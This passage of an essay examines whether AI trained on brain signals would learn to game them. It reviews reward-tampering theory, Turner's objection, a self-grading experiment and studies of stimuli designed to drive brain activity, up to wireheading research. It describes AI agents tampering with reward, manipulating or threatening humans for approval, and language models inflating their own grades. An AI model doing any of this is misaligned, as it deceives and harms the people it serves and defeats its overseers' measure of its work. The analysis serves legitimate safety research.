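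In their graph for an agent that gets its reward from a human, the agent's action changes the state of the world, the human observes the state, and the human then gives a reward. The designers want the agent to earn its reward by improving the state. But the graph also has arrows from the action straight to each later step:

- The agent can act on the reward itself. A robot with a reward button on its head could bang its head against a wall.
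- It can act on what the human observes, for example by slipping flattering stories into their news feed.
- It can act on the human, by supplying a drug that makes them approve of anything, or by threatening to break their vinyl records one at a time until they give full marks.

Everitt and Hutter prove that if an agent maximizes the sum of its rewards, any history in which it always receives the maximum reward is optimal, regardless of which of these routes produced that history.

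If a program computes the reward, a partial remedy is to have the agent simulate possible futures and score each one with its current reward program, instead of predicting its future rewards. A cleaning robot might consider replacing that program with one that always outputs 1. The current program would give that future a low score because the floor would still be dirty. This removes the incentive to change the program, but the robot could still gain by covering its camera so that no dirt is visible. Everitt and colleagues later described separate design principles for tampering with the reward program and tampering with its input. They showed that, together, these principles can prevent an agent from having tampering as an instrumental goal, meaning one it adopts because it serves another goal.

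### When the sensor is a person

With RLNF, developers could freeze the decoder in the same way, so the tutor would gain nothing by altering it. But here the pupil takes the camera's place, and the tutor is supposed to influence the pupil.

Freezing the person is much harder, because nobody has a written copy of a pupil's judgment to apply to simulated futures. An agent could try to infer one from past rewards, but Everitt and Hutter point out strong limits on what it could learn if some of those rewards were already corrupt. They conclude that using a human as the source of reward creates more problems than it solves. An encoding model built in September could serve as a frozen copy of the pupil's reactions, but by spring the child would have changed and the tutor would be relying on an outdated copy.

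*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) addresses this last problem. In its model, a person's tastes can change, the AI can influence the change, and the same event can be worth different amounts under old and new tastes. Suppose the pupil starts out mildly bored by fractions. After a month of good lessons, the pupil would like fractions, but after a month of sticker games, the pupil would crave stickers. The table gives invented scores for how rewarding each activity is under each set of tastes.

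| Whose tastes decide | Fractions | Sticker games |
|---|---|---|
| The pupil at the start | 1 | 4 |
| The pupil that month's activity would produce | 6 | 9 |
| A pupil who has come to like fractions | 6 | 3 |

A live brain signal corresponds to the middle row, where the tutor does best by creating a craving and then satisfying it. Judging the tutor by the pupil's original tastes doesn't help, because those favor stickers too. It would also give the tutor no credit for teaching anyone to enjoy something new. The bottom row gives the answer a parent would want, but only because somebody decided in advance that the pupil should like fractions.

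The paper compares eight ways to define an AI's goal when people's tastes can change. Each either may fail to prevent undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. The paper also shows that existing alignment techniques may systematically reward questionable influence.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang similarly found that optimizing the measure could become harmful even in a simple simulation of a recommendation system whose suggestions change what its user likes. They argue that testing an algorithm on a fixed dataset can't reveal this, because the people in the dataset don't react to the algorithm. The robot-arm experiments that used old brain recordings have the same limitation.

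### Would training find the trick?

The argument so far concerns which behavior would score highest. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, disputes the assumption that a trained system will aim for that behavior. In the essay *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022), Turner argues that reward is better understood as something that shapes an agent than as something it wants. When the musical pizza earns 0.8, the training algorithm strengthens whatever computations led the tutor to show it. The tutor doesn't need any concept of the headband for this to happen, let alone a desire for high readings. It could end up with only a habit of showing pizzas. If it never tries to overwrite the headband's file, training never reinforces overwriting it. An agent that understood how overwriting the file would affect it might even avoid doing so, as people avoid an addictive drug.

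This is a good objection to treating every reinforcement learner as a reward maximizer. Suppose training maximizes reward minus β times the KL divergence. The best policy then multiplies each action's starting probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Say the tutor initially uses confetti in 1% of lessons, and confetti earns 0.35 more than the other actions, which all earn the same. The best policy uses confetti 25% of the time when β is 0.1 and 92% of the time when β is 0.05.

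If the starting probability is zero, it stays at zero, as Turner would expect. If it is one in a billion, then with β at 0.05 the best policy raises it to only about one in a million. With a much weaker penalty, the best policy would use confetti almost every time, but a real training run of a few thousand lessons would probably never include it and so could not reinforce it.

Turner's argument is therefore most convincing for tricks that the system is very unlikely to attempt by accident, such as overwriting a file of readings, especially if a half-finished attempt brings no reward. But ordinary exploration and gradual reinforcement are enough to produce the confetti. A tutor will sometimes use a more cheerful voice, and if the reading goes up, it will do so more often. Then it may add a jingle, then a jingle after every correct answer, then a pause before the jingle. Each step is a small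 variation on what the tutor already does, and each raises the reading. The tutor could arrive at the confetti and the near misses without ever representing the headband or planning to manipulate anyone.

It would also be hard to train this tendency out while keeping the creativity. In *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that no principled line separates a clever solution the designer hadn't thought of from a loophole in the specification. A search broad enough to find a clever new way of explaining eighths could also find the confetti. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), which tests language models in small grid worlds built to study safety problems, suggests that better exploration and better credit for past actions may not be enough to stop reward hacking.

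Africa and Ting's self-grading experiment directly tests whether a model can find a trick through reinforcement alone. The two models summarized news stories, did arithmetic and classified film reviews. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. In a comparison version, the model graded itself in the same way, but an outside measure of the answer's quality set the reward. The difference between the two versions isolates the effect of letting the model's own grade set the reward.

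For summaries, the models' self-assigned grades exceeded the outside measure by about 0.92 when the grades set the reward and by about 0.55 when they didn't, so control of the reward accounts for roughly 0.37 of the gap. The other 0.55 points to overconfidence, but part of it may come from the outside measure, ROUGE, which counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary. Even good summaries usually score well below 1 on it. For film reviews, where the right answer is clearer, grades that set the reward were only about 0.20 too high. When grades didn't affect the reward, there was little or no inflation in film reviews or arithmetic.

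Africa and Ting suggest that vague tasks encourage the trick because honest work pays less reliably there, while a high grade always pays. If so, it is a bad sign for a tutor, since few things are vaguer than whether a lesson went well. (Language models trained on user approval provide evidence from larger systems.)

The experiment supports the reply to Turner, because the models learned to inflate their grades within 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement, and nothing in the setup required them to want reward. But the trick was very easy to find, because the models already wrote a grade after every answer and only had to write a higher one. An AI tutor can't set the pupil's brain activity directly, so it has to discover which pictures, sounds and words produce the activity that the decoder rewards.

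## Can images, sounds and words be designed to drive brain activity?

The tutor has no electrodes, so it can raise the headband's reading only through what the pupil sees, hears and reads. Neuroscientists have been testing how much such stimuli can drive brain activity, because a picture that makes a group of brain cells respond as strongly as possible is a good clue to what those cells do. Their methods work on areas that handle vision and language, and in one small experiment they also affected activity in the amygdala, a deep region involved in emotion. None of the experiments below targeted the circuits behind wanting and liking.

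### From recordings to a stimulus

The review *Convolutional neural networks for vision neuroscience* sets out the procedure that most of these studies follow. Researchers first record how a brain responds to many pictures. They put the same pictures through an artificial neural network that can already recognize objects, and fit an encoding model that predicts the brain's response from the network's internal activity. Often the model is just a weighted sum,

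ŷ(x) = w · f(x) + b

where x is a picture, f(x) is the list of numbers the network computes from it, and ŷ(x) is the predicted response. Ridge regression, a common way of choosing the weights w, minimizes

Σ (yᵢ − ŷ(xᵢ))² + λ‖w‖²

over the recorded pictures, where yᵢ is the measured response to picture i. The last term penalizes large weights, which helps to keep the model from fitting noise in the recordings.

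Researchers then search for the x with the highest ŷ(x). A black-and-white picture 100 pixels on a side can take about 10^3010 forms, so nobody can try them all. Researchers can instead rank a library of existing pictures, repeatedly change one picture slightly in whichever direction raises the prediction, or breed pictures over many generations. Finally, they show the pictures with the highest predictions to an animal or person and measure the response.

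As with the simulated pupil, the search needs only computing time, but it will favor pictures whose effect the model overestimates. The effect is a prediction until somebody measures the response.

### Pictures bred by monkeys' neurons

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) scored images using the responses of live neurons instead of an encoding model. They recorded from the inferior temporal cortex of six macaques, where many cells respond to things like faces, bodies or places.

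Each experiment began with 40 random gray textures. The monkey kept its eyes on a fixed point while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second, and the researchers counted the electrical spikes that followed. An image generator built every picture from a list of 4,096 numbers, which the researchers treated as genes. They kept the ten lists whose pictures had produced the most spikes, made 30 more by mixing and mutating high-scoring lists, and showed the 40 resulting pictures. Each experiment lasted one to three hours and up to 250 generations, depending on how long the monkey was willing to look.

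Responses to the bred pictures changed significantly in 45 of 46 experiments, and the average rise ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second across the animals. Ponce and colleagues also compared each site's strongest response to a bred picture with its strongest response to an ordinary one. The two differed clearly in 25 of the 46 experiments, and the bred picture produced the stronger response in 24 of those.

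The winning images looked odd. Among 2,550 ordinary images, those that drove one neuron most strongly included monkeys' heads and torsos. The images bred for that neuron repeatedly showed a brown shape topped by a smaller pinkish or brown one with dark spots. A recording site in another monkey responded slightly more to photographs of a person in a mask and gown, who visited the animals every day, than to any image bred for it.

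Images that strongly activate the same visual neuron don't have to show similar things. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge. A picture can therefore activate a visual neuron very strongly without showing anything the viewer cares about.

On the same day in May 2019, Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo of MIT published a study that did use an encoding model. They targeted V4, an area in the middle of the visual system. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, which reuses the study's recordings, describes three macaques looking at 640 gray pictures of objects such as boats, chairs and fruit, pasted onto unrelated backgrounds. The team used the model to create pictures that should push a chosen site in V4 beyond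 its usual range of activity.

Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity*, a reprint of MIT's announcement, reports that the synthetic pictures produced about 40% more activity on average than ordinary ones. For most of the neurons tested, the team could also raise one neuron's activity with little increase in its neighbors. The model was nearly 90% accurate at predicting responses to ordinary pictures but only about 54% accurate for the synthetic ones, though that was still good enough for the synthetic pictures to beat the ordinary ones. The drop in accuracy is another case of the extremal problem, since the search leads to the kinds of pictures the model has had the least training on.

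Scientists disagree about whether such networks explain how vision works. DiCarlo told MIT News that instead of debating this, the team had shown the models were already powerful enough for an important new use. A tutor would likewise only need to predict how the pupil's brain would respond well enough to choose the next picture, without understanding how that brain works.

Recording from live neurons measures their actual responses, but a session allowed at most about 10,000 stimulus presentations. An encoding model can score millions of candidates, though its predictions can be wrong. A tutor's developers would face the same choice between a live pupil and a simulated one.

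### The sentences that work the brain hardest

A tutor works mostly with words. The best test of whether words can be designed to drive brain activity is *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models* (Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues, 2024). The study targeted the language network, a set of areas on the left side of the brain that respond to speech, writing and sign language.

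Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in an fMRI scanner. The researchers then fitted an encoding model to predict the average brain response from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an early large language model. Its predictions for new sentences had a correlation of 0.38 with the measured responses. Because of noise in the recordings, even a perfect model would reach only about 0.56.

They then ranked about 1.8 million sentences from books, websites and other collections by predicted brain response, and took the 250 highest and the 250 lowest. The high group included "Turin loves me not, nor will." and "Jiffy Lube of -- of therapies, yes." The low group included "We were sitting on the couch." and "They walked out onto the balcony."

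New volunteers, whose brain data had not been used to fit the model, read these sentences along with the original 1,000 or a sample of them. A smaller exploratory test used sentences that the researchers made by altering random ones step by step. The table shows how brain responses to the new sentences differed from responses to the originals.

| Test | People | Sentences meant to drive | Sentences meant to suppress |
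|---|---|---|---|
| Found by search, shown in mixed order | 3 | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| Found by search, grouped by type | 4 | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| Made by altering random sentences | 2 | 57% higher | no suppression |

The effect went in the same direction in new people, which is impressive for such a complicated kind of stimulus. Its size is much less certain. It was 85.7% in one test and 12.9% in the other, which had more people. One possible reason for the gap is that people who read one strange sentence after another come to expect them. The two tests also used different methods of analysis, so comparing them can't show whether this explanation is right.

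To find out which features drew the strongest responses, Tuckute and colleagues had thousands of people rate the sentences online. The network responded more to surprising sentences and to those that people judged uncommon. It responded less to sentences that were easy to picture, and slightly less to positive ones. How exciting a sentence was had no clear effect. The response was strongest for sentences in the middle of the range for grammar and plausibility, because a jumble of words gives the network little to process and a plain sentence is easy to process.

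The language network really was more active, as the model had predicted, so the measurement was not at fault. But suppose a developer took that activity as a sign of engagement with the lesson and rewarded the tutor for it. "Cut the pizza into eight equal slices" would probably score badly, because it is ordinary, clear and easy to picture. The tutor would learn to write sentences more like the one about Jiffy Lube, which would increase activity in the pupil's language network but leave the pupil understanding less about eighths.

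### Pictures for chosen parts of the human brain

Researchers can't normally put electrodes into healthy people, so human studies with pictures rely mostly on fMRI. An early system, NeuroGen, combined an image generator with an encoding model. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023) describes how NeuroGen searched for pictures to target a given brain region. The system made 100 pictures in each of 1,000 categories, picked the categories with the best predicted responses, and then fine-tuned the generator's random input.

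In *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, Shinkle and Lescroart (2025) designed pictures without an image generator. They fitted an encoding model to fMRI recordings of people watching film clips. Starting from random noise, they then changed the picture 2,500 times, each time in the direction that raised the predicted response. Pictures designed for a face-selective region developed eyes and mouths, and pictures for a region that responds to scenes came to look like places.

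Two people viewed the pictures in a scanner. In each person, four of the five regions tested responded more strongly to pictures made for that region than to pictures made for other regions. The difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and in one for the other. In a second test, four people viewed pictures based on the average of four other people's predicted responses, and three of the five regions responded significantly more to pictures made for that region.

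This is good evidence that the pictures activate the intended region, even in strangers. But the comparison was with pictures made for other regions. A region that responds to faces should respond more to a synthetic face than to a synthetic street, but that doesn't show it responds more to the synthetic face than to a photograph of a real one.

### The amygdala

Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroVolve*, compared generated pictures with the best photographs they could find. NeuroVolve searches an AI model's numerical descriptions of pictures and turns the best description into an image. Its encoding models are based on data from eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a scanner.

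Most of the results are predictions about visual areas. During the search for pictures that would activate a face region, a picture of a cat gradually turned into faces. Searching for pictures that would raise activity in the face region and lower it in the scene region produced faces on blank backgrounds. The pictures also differed between people in ways that partly matched the differences between their favorite photographs. Chen and colleagues report that in their earlier work, pictures tailored to one person activated some visual regions more than pictures made for the average brain or for someone else. A tutor that works with one child for a year would have plenty of time for this tailoring.

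The researchers tested the generated pictures on a second model that took no part in the search, in case the pictures only exploited errors in the encoding model. For most people and brain regions, the second model predicted stronger responses to the generated pictures than to the best photographs. This check is useful but not fully independent, because both models were trained on recordings from the same eight people.

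For the amygdala they measured the response in new people. An earlier study, *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, had created images to drive encoding models of this region and tested them on the models. Chen and colleagues prepared five sets of 65 pictures:

- photographs with the highest predicted amygdala response, out of 72,000
- photographs with the lowest
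- photographs with a predicted response closest to average
- the average photographs, altered by NeuroVolve to raise the response
- the same photographs, altered to lower it

The altered pictures meant to raise activity mostly showed people with strong expressions, including smiles, open mouths and visible teeth. The ones meant to lower it mostly showed buildings and vehicles, with no people.

Seven people saw every picture twice, for two seconds each time, and the researchers excluded one person for moving too much. In the other six, the pictures altered to raise amygdala activity produced more of it than the average photographs did. The pictures altered to lower it produced less, but that difference could have been chance. The researchers averaged the six people's responses before comparing pictures, so the results are better evidence about these pictures than about people in general.

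The generated pictures did no better than the best of 72,000 photographs. This weakens one fear about designed stimuli, that an AI could invent an image with a power over people that nothing in ordinary life has. But it also suggests that an AI with a large enough library may not need to invent anything. In the language study, picking from 1.8 million sentences worked too.

A stronger attempt is possible. Chen and colleagues used models of the average brain and expect that models built from more data on a single person might do better. They also stopped each search at the first checked point where 95% of the predicted change had appeared, because later pictures often looked very much alike and they wanted variety for their experiment. A program rewarded only for the response would gain nothing by stopping there.

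It is also unclear what an AI would achieve by learning to raise activity in the amygdala. A picture that does so has produced some emotional response, or at least activated a region that responds to faces. The measurement doesn't show whether the viewer was happier, and the volunteers' only task in the scanner was to press a button when a picture repeated.

### Video

A tutor can show much more than still pictures. *NEvo* (Tang, Salehi and colleagues, 2026) extended the search to two-second videos. The system describes each video with a list of choices, such as the subject, lighting, camera movement and action. It evolves these lists in two stages, first for a still image and then for the motion. An encoding model scores every candidate.

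The winning videos resemble what neuroscientists would expect. Videos for regions that respond to motion showed sweeping movement, and videos for a region linked to social interaction showed people or creatures doing things together. When the researchers made every video start from the same picture of two stacked plasticine discs, the discs in the social region's videos developed face-like features and interacted. Movement increased the predicted response most in a motion area called MT, and only a little in the face area.

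On average, the videos ranked near the 99.8th percentile of predicted responses to a large collection of real clips, so again, a few real clips would presumably have done about as well. All of these effects are predictions, which Tang and colleagues offer as hypotheses for later experiments. The model that guided the search also produced the scores. Some of the plasticine creatures may drive the social region very strongly, but others may score highly only because of errors in the model, and researchers would need to scan people's brains to find out which.

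### Steering by live EEG

*MindPilot* is the system most like a tutor with a headband, because it can choose pictures using EEG from the person looking at them. Much of the evidence for it comes from simulations that used a neural network in place of a real viewer to predict the EEG each picture would cause. The networks' predictions correlated with real EEG at about 0.3, not far below the researchers' lower-bound estimate of about 0.39 for the highest correlation that noise would allow. In one set of simulations, the match to a target pattern rose from an average of 0.60 for random pictures to 0.85 for the best ones found.

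The researchers also ran two experiments with ten people, but only one experiment used brain signals to choose the pictures. In that experiment, each person memorized a target picture and then looked at others. The system chose what to show next by comparing the person's EEG with the target pattern. Over ten rounds, people rated the pictures as increasingly similar to the target picture.

The EEG scores also correlated with those ratings, but this analysis covers only six people. The researchers excluded the other four because of poor recordings, and their documentation gives no numerical cutoff. With so few people, the choice of whom to exclude could affect the result a good deal.

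The other experiment tried to improve people's mood. Participants rated how each picture made them feel, from 0 for sad to 1 for happy, and the average rose from 0.45 to 0.60. The system chose the pictures using these ratings, not EEG, so the experiment is closer to RLHF than to RLNF. It shows that a search can find pictures that people say make them feel better, but not that an AI can do this by reading their brains.

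Quite different pictures can produce similar EEG, a limitation of *MindPilot* that matters for any neural reward signal. If a developer chose a target pattern because it appeared when pupils understood a lesson, an AI tutor could match it just as well with a picture unrelated to the lesson.

### Sounds

The evidence for sounds is thinner. In the MindMelody pilot, Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler version that used a single overall estimate of the listener's mood instead of tracking changes in it. This version raised the EEG estimate of pleasantness by 0.14, compared with 0.22 for the full system.

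The listeners' ratings agreed with the EEG. Without knowing which system they were hearing, they rated the simpler version 3.82 out of 5 for helpfulness and the full one 4.18. So a system can drive a brain signal and also please the person, at least when it aims for a modest change in mood and hasn't searched very hard.

### Why a reward circuit is a harder target

The second premise of the argument against RLNF is that the AI can raise the signal without doing the person any good. The experiments support this well for visual and language areas, where a brown blob or a garbled sentence can produce a strong response without benefiting anyone. Extending the premise to a signal of pleasure or approval takes several more steps of inference.

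One obstacle is that activity deep in the brain is hard to record. Responses in the amygdala are so noisy that Chen and colleagues had to model the average of the whole region instead of its separate parts. The striatum is also deep in the brain, so a developer using a headband would have to rely on signals near the surface that only correlate with reward.

Expectations are a bigger obstacle. These encoding models treat each picture, sentence or short clip by itself, which is reasonable for a cell that responds to faces, because it will keep responding to them. A reward circuit responds to prediction errors, which fade as the pupil gets used to the confetti, so there may be no single best picture for it. The search would have to look for sequences, with build-ups, surprises and changes of routine. Nobody in these studies attempted that, but a tutor that sees the same pupil every day would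 be well placed to.

The measured effects are also brief. Ponce and colleagues stopped counting spikes a fifth of a second after the picture appeared, and in the amygdala study each picture stayed on screen for two seconds. None of these measurements shows whether anyone felt different an hour later or wanted to return to the pictures.

Even small, brief effects are a concern, because gradual reinforcement needs only a difference that recurs often enough for the algorithm to pick up. Such effects would slow the tutor's drift toward higher readings, and noise might hide them altogether, but they wouldn't reverse the drift.

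The same methods could have medical uses. Neuroscience News reports that Bashivan hoped a model of the neurons involved in emotion could one day help treat disorders such as depression. Tuckute and colleagues suggest that sentences chosen to produce a strong response could help surgeons locate a patient's language areas quickly. In both cases, a clinician would decide which response to aim for and could check whether the patient benefits.

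### Scoring advertisements by predicted brain response

Meta's TRIBE v2, released in March 2026, is an encoding model that predicts brain activity from video, sound and language. Other developers have since built tools that use its predictions to score advertisements. Such a tool lets a company compare a thousand versions of an advertisement overnight without showing any of them to a viewer. An AI that writes and edits advertisements could use the same score as its reward, and would then be trained on predicted brain responses.

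The existence of such tools isn't evidence that they work. A high score predicts that certain brain areas will respond, and many areas respond strongly to faces, movement and sentences that are hard to read. To test whether the score predicts anything an advertiser cares about, researchers would have to show people high-scoring and low-scoring advertisements and compare what they remember, like or buy. They would have to ask separately whether those people were glad to have seen the advertisements.

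## What happens when reward circuits are stimulated directly?

An advertisement can reach the brain's reward circuits only through the senses, but an electrode can activate them directly, even when nothing good has happened. Experiments with such electrodes gave wireheading its name. They are also the most direct evidence that a reward signal can increase without making a person better off, although the stimulation didn't come to dominate the behavior of every animal or person who received it.

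### An electrode that missed

James Olds and Peter Milner discovered the effect by accident at McGill University in 1953. HedWeb's *James Olds* reproduces an account that Olds wrote three years later. The two were exploring a brain area involved in sleep, but in one rat the electrode landed in a different pathway. They gave the rat a mild shock to the brain whenever it went to corner A of a large box, and it kept going back. At first they thought the shock made it curious. The next day they rewarded each step toward corner B with a shock, and the rat was there within five minutes. After that they could steer it almost anywhere in the box.

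They then kept the rat from eating for 24 hours and put it in a T-shaped maze, with food at the end of both arms and a shock halfway along the right arm. The rat learned to run to the halfway point, where it always stopped instead of going on to the food.

In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats stimulate their own brains by pressing a lever. Pressing delivered current during a three-hour period and did nothing during the half hour that followed, and the researchers compared how much of each period the rats spent pressing (NeuWrite West, *Olds & Milner, 1954*). The reinforcing effect was most striking in the septal area, in the middle of the brain just above the hypothalamus. At many other sites the current made no difference, and at some the rats did everything they could to avoid it.

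The first rat to use the lever took a few minutes to learn and then pressed about once every five seconds. When the experimenters turned off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single shock from the experimenters started it pressing again.

### Why the site matters

In *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, Olds (1958) reviewed several years of these experiments. After exploring the box, a rat pressed the pedal by chance at most five times an hour, but with a rewarding current it pressed at least 200 times an hour. In one survey of 76 electrodes, rats worked for the current at 36 sites, avoided it at 11, and did neither at 29. Stimulating a part of the midbrain produced the highest rates, up to 7,000 presses an hour. Rates of around 5,000 were common at the back of the hypothalamus, compared with 400 to 1,100 at its front and about 200 at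 the front of the forebrain.

These rates don't measure amounts of pleasure. Olds thought a site's top rate probably depended on how many reward cells surrounded the electrode's tip, because a stronger current reaches cells farther away. In the middle of the hypothalamus, turning up the current sometimes made rats press less, apparently because it reached cells with the opposite effect.

Olds also found evidence that the rats wanted the current and weren't just pressing out of some compulsion that came from being shut in a small box. Hungry rats learned a maze for current almost as quickly as other hungry rats learned it for food. Their first run of each day, before they had received any current, took over 100 seconds on day one, then about 50, 30 and 12 seconds on the next three days, so they evidently remembered the current overnight and went looking for it. Rats also crossed an electrified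 floor to get it, and endured far more painful foot shocks than rats that had gone 24 hours without food would endure for a meal.

Some of the rats were eventually satiated. One with an electrode in the septal area pressed the lever 1,000 times in a daily one-hour session, but only about 1,000 times in total when it had the lever for 24 hours. Another, with an electrode in the hypothalamus, pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate.

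In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy offered rats food and brain stimulation at the same time, for a limited period each day. Some rats spent the period pressing a lever for stimulation and starved. The popular image of a rat that presses a lever until it dies owes a lot to this result, but these rats had no other time to eat. A rat with food in its cage all day could press for an hour and eat afterward. The experiment shows that rats may choose stimulation over food even when they badly need to eat, but not that rats with electrodes generally starve.

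### The mice that stopped

An electrode affects all kinds of cells near its tip. With a newer method called optogenetics, researchers make only certain cells produce a light-sensitive protein, then switch those cells on with laser light through a thin fiber. In *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* (2015), Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues used optogenetics to let mice stimulate their own dopamine cells in the midbrain.

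Pressing a lever delivered bursts of light that imitated the cells' natural response to a reward. The mice quickly learned to press, and by the end of 12 days they were reaching the limit of 80 rewards in less than an hour. When some of them returned to the box a month later, the lever turned on only the lamp that used to signal the laser, but they still pressed it eagerly.

The researchers then paired every third reward with a mild foot shock. They ran the same test on mice that had learned to press for cocaine or sugar. In the table, mice that "kept going" took at least 80% as many rewards as before, and mice that "stopped" cut back by more than 80%.

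| Reward | Mice tested | Kept going | Stopped | In between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light on dopamine cells | 34 | 23 | 10 | 1 |
| Cocaine | 22 | 5 | 16 | 1 |
| Sugar | 13 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

Pascoli and colleagues suggest that stimulating dopamine cells directly may be more addictive than any drug. Their comparison between light and cocaine is more informative than their result for sugar, because they deliberately chose a shock strong enough to stop mice from pressing for sugar.

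It's harder to explain why a third of the mice gave up the light. Before the shocks began, they had taken as much of it as the mice that persevered and worked about as hard for it. In a separate group of mice, those that persevered were no less sensitive to pain. The main difference was that by the end of training, the mice that would later persevere were making more useless presses in the five seconds between earning the light and receiving it. Since this habit developed during training, the researchers doubt that vulnerability is entirely inborn.

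They traced the difference partly to the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes that helps weigh choices. When they gave 16 trained mice a drug that quieted its cells, only five persevered through the shocks. In a later test without the drug, 14 did. The test with the drug always came first, so the mice's earlier experience of the shocks may explain some of the increase, but five out of 16 is also well below the 23 out of 34 that persevered in the original group.

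In *Stochastic synaptic plasticity underlying compulsion in a model of addiction*, Pascoli (2018) provides stronger evidence of cause and effect. Strengthening the connections from this region to the striatum made mice that had stopped start pressing compulsively, and weakening them had the opposite effect on mice that had persevered. In *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same split between mice and linked it to a midbrain area involved in defense, which responded less to the shocks in mice that kept going. Both groups had again been equally motivated to get the light. A strong reward signal therefore isn't enough to produce compulsion, which also depends on how the rest of the brain registers punishment.

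### Heath's patients

Robert Heath, a psychiatrist at Tulane University, extended these experiments to people. In a 1963 study, his group implanted electrodes in eight structures in a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button. They kept changing which electrode each control operated. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”*, a paper on the ethics of brain stimulation, uses this experiment as its clear example of mind control.

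Heath's best-known subject is the man he called B-19. *Septal stimulation for the initiation of heterosexual behavior in a homosexual male* (Moan and Heath, 1972) describes him as a 24-year-old with epilepsy who had been hospitalized repeatedly for suicidal depression. Moan and Heath stimulated his septal area in an attempt to make him heterosexual. Scientific American's *Bizarre Brain-Implant Experiment Sought to “Cure” Homosexuality* reports that when Heath let him control the current, B-19 stimulated himself 1,200 times in three hours. On other occasions he did so 900 and 1,500 times. He reported pleasure, alertness and warmth, and protested whenever Heath took the device away.

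The study was abusive. Homosexuality isn't an illness, and B-19 was in a poor position to refuse because he was in police custody for possessing marijuana when he agreed to the study. The Tulane Hullabaloo's *Tulane Medical School’s controversial history of gay conversion therapy* reports that the researchers hired a 21-year-old sex worker, stimulated B-19's brain, and recorded its activity while the two had sex. Over the next 11 months, he was sexually active with both men and women. Heath also tested a drug on a prisoner for the CIA, according to The Independent's *The man who fried gay people’s brains*.

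The abuse also weakens the evidence. B-19's reports of pleasure come to us through Heath, who wanted the treatment to work, and B-19 had good reason to tell him what he hoped to hear. People who later tried to consult Heath's records found them sealed.

Portenoy and colleagues published a less tainted case in 1986. Doctors had implanted an electrode in a woman's thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, to relieve chronic pain, and she could adjust the current at home. She came to spend entire days stimulating herself, neglecting her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged her family to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back soon afterward. This is a single case, and most patients with implants don't behave this way, but it shows that the effect can occur in humans as well as in laboratory animals.

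### The patient who asked for more

Doctors now use deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver regular pulses, mainly for movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease, and experimentally in psychiatry. In 2012 Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins described a man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. Raising the voltage also improved his mood. He asked his doctors to turn it up to make him happier, although the treatment was already controlling his symptoms.

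The doctors declined the patient's request. The implant was there to treat his illness, and they weren't obliged to make him happier than treatment required. Very high settings could also produce euphoria that impaired his judgment, including about the settings themselves.

The patient had a reasonable case. It was his brain, he had asked calmly, and people are free to pursue happiness in riskier ways. He also did not press a button thousands of times. His experience supports the claim that current can raise happiness itself, not just a craving for more current. But the doctors were trying to make him well, which gave them a reason to refuse. An AI trained with RLNF would lack that reason, and it would earn more reward each time it increased the current.

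### Did they enjoy it?

Many researchers now think that many of these animals and patients wanted the stimulation without much liking it, although Olds believed he had found pleasure in the brain. The lever and maze experiments can't separate wanting from liking, because they measure only how hard an animal works for the current. When a free shock gets a sleeping rat to start pressing again, the rat may have enjoyed the shock, or the shock may only have made it want another.

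This view rests partly on Berridge's finding that dopamine makes rats pursue sweet food without making them react to it more happily. *The Effects of Electrical and Optical Stimulation of Midbrain Dopaminergic Neurons* adds evidence from rats that pressed to stimulate their own dopamine cells with light. Rats make ultrasonic calls at around 50 kilohertz in situations they seem to find pleasant, such as play. Over the first half hour, the rats kept pressing steadily while their calls declined. For the rest of the two-hour session they pressed more, if anything, and hardly called at all, a change that measuring the pressing alone would have missed. However, this result comes from only four rats, and the calls may reflect excitement at the start of a session rather than enjoyment of the light.

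Some of the human evidence supports this. In *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a 1963 report on two patients, Heath himself concluded that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. The woman who begged her family to take her device away clearly wanted the current at other times, but this desire was part of what she objected to.

B-19 reported pleasure and the 2012 patient became happier, which suggests that this doesn't apply to everyone. Electrodes in different places have different effects, and the same current may produce both craving and pleasure. The distinction matters less for RLNF than it might seem, because a tutor could raise either one without helping the pupil.

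### Software that controls the current

In most deep brain stimulation, a doctor chooses the settings for the current. In closed-loop stimulation, a device records brain activity and adjusts the current in response. This is the closest existing technology to a machine that acts on a person's mood and reads the result from their brain.

*Closed-loop neuromodulation*, a review from September 2026, describes a study of one patient with severe depression. The researchers first used temporary electrodes to find a brain signal that tracked the patient's symptoms, which turned out to be a fast rhythm in the amygdala. They then implanted a device that stimulated a region around the lower striatum whenever the signal appeared. In its simplest form the rule is

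if b > θ, deliver a burst of current; otherwise do nothing

where b is the strength of the signal and θ is a threshold. The patient's depression lifted quickly and stayed away.

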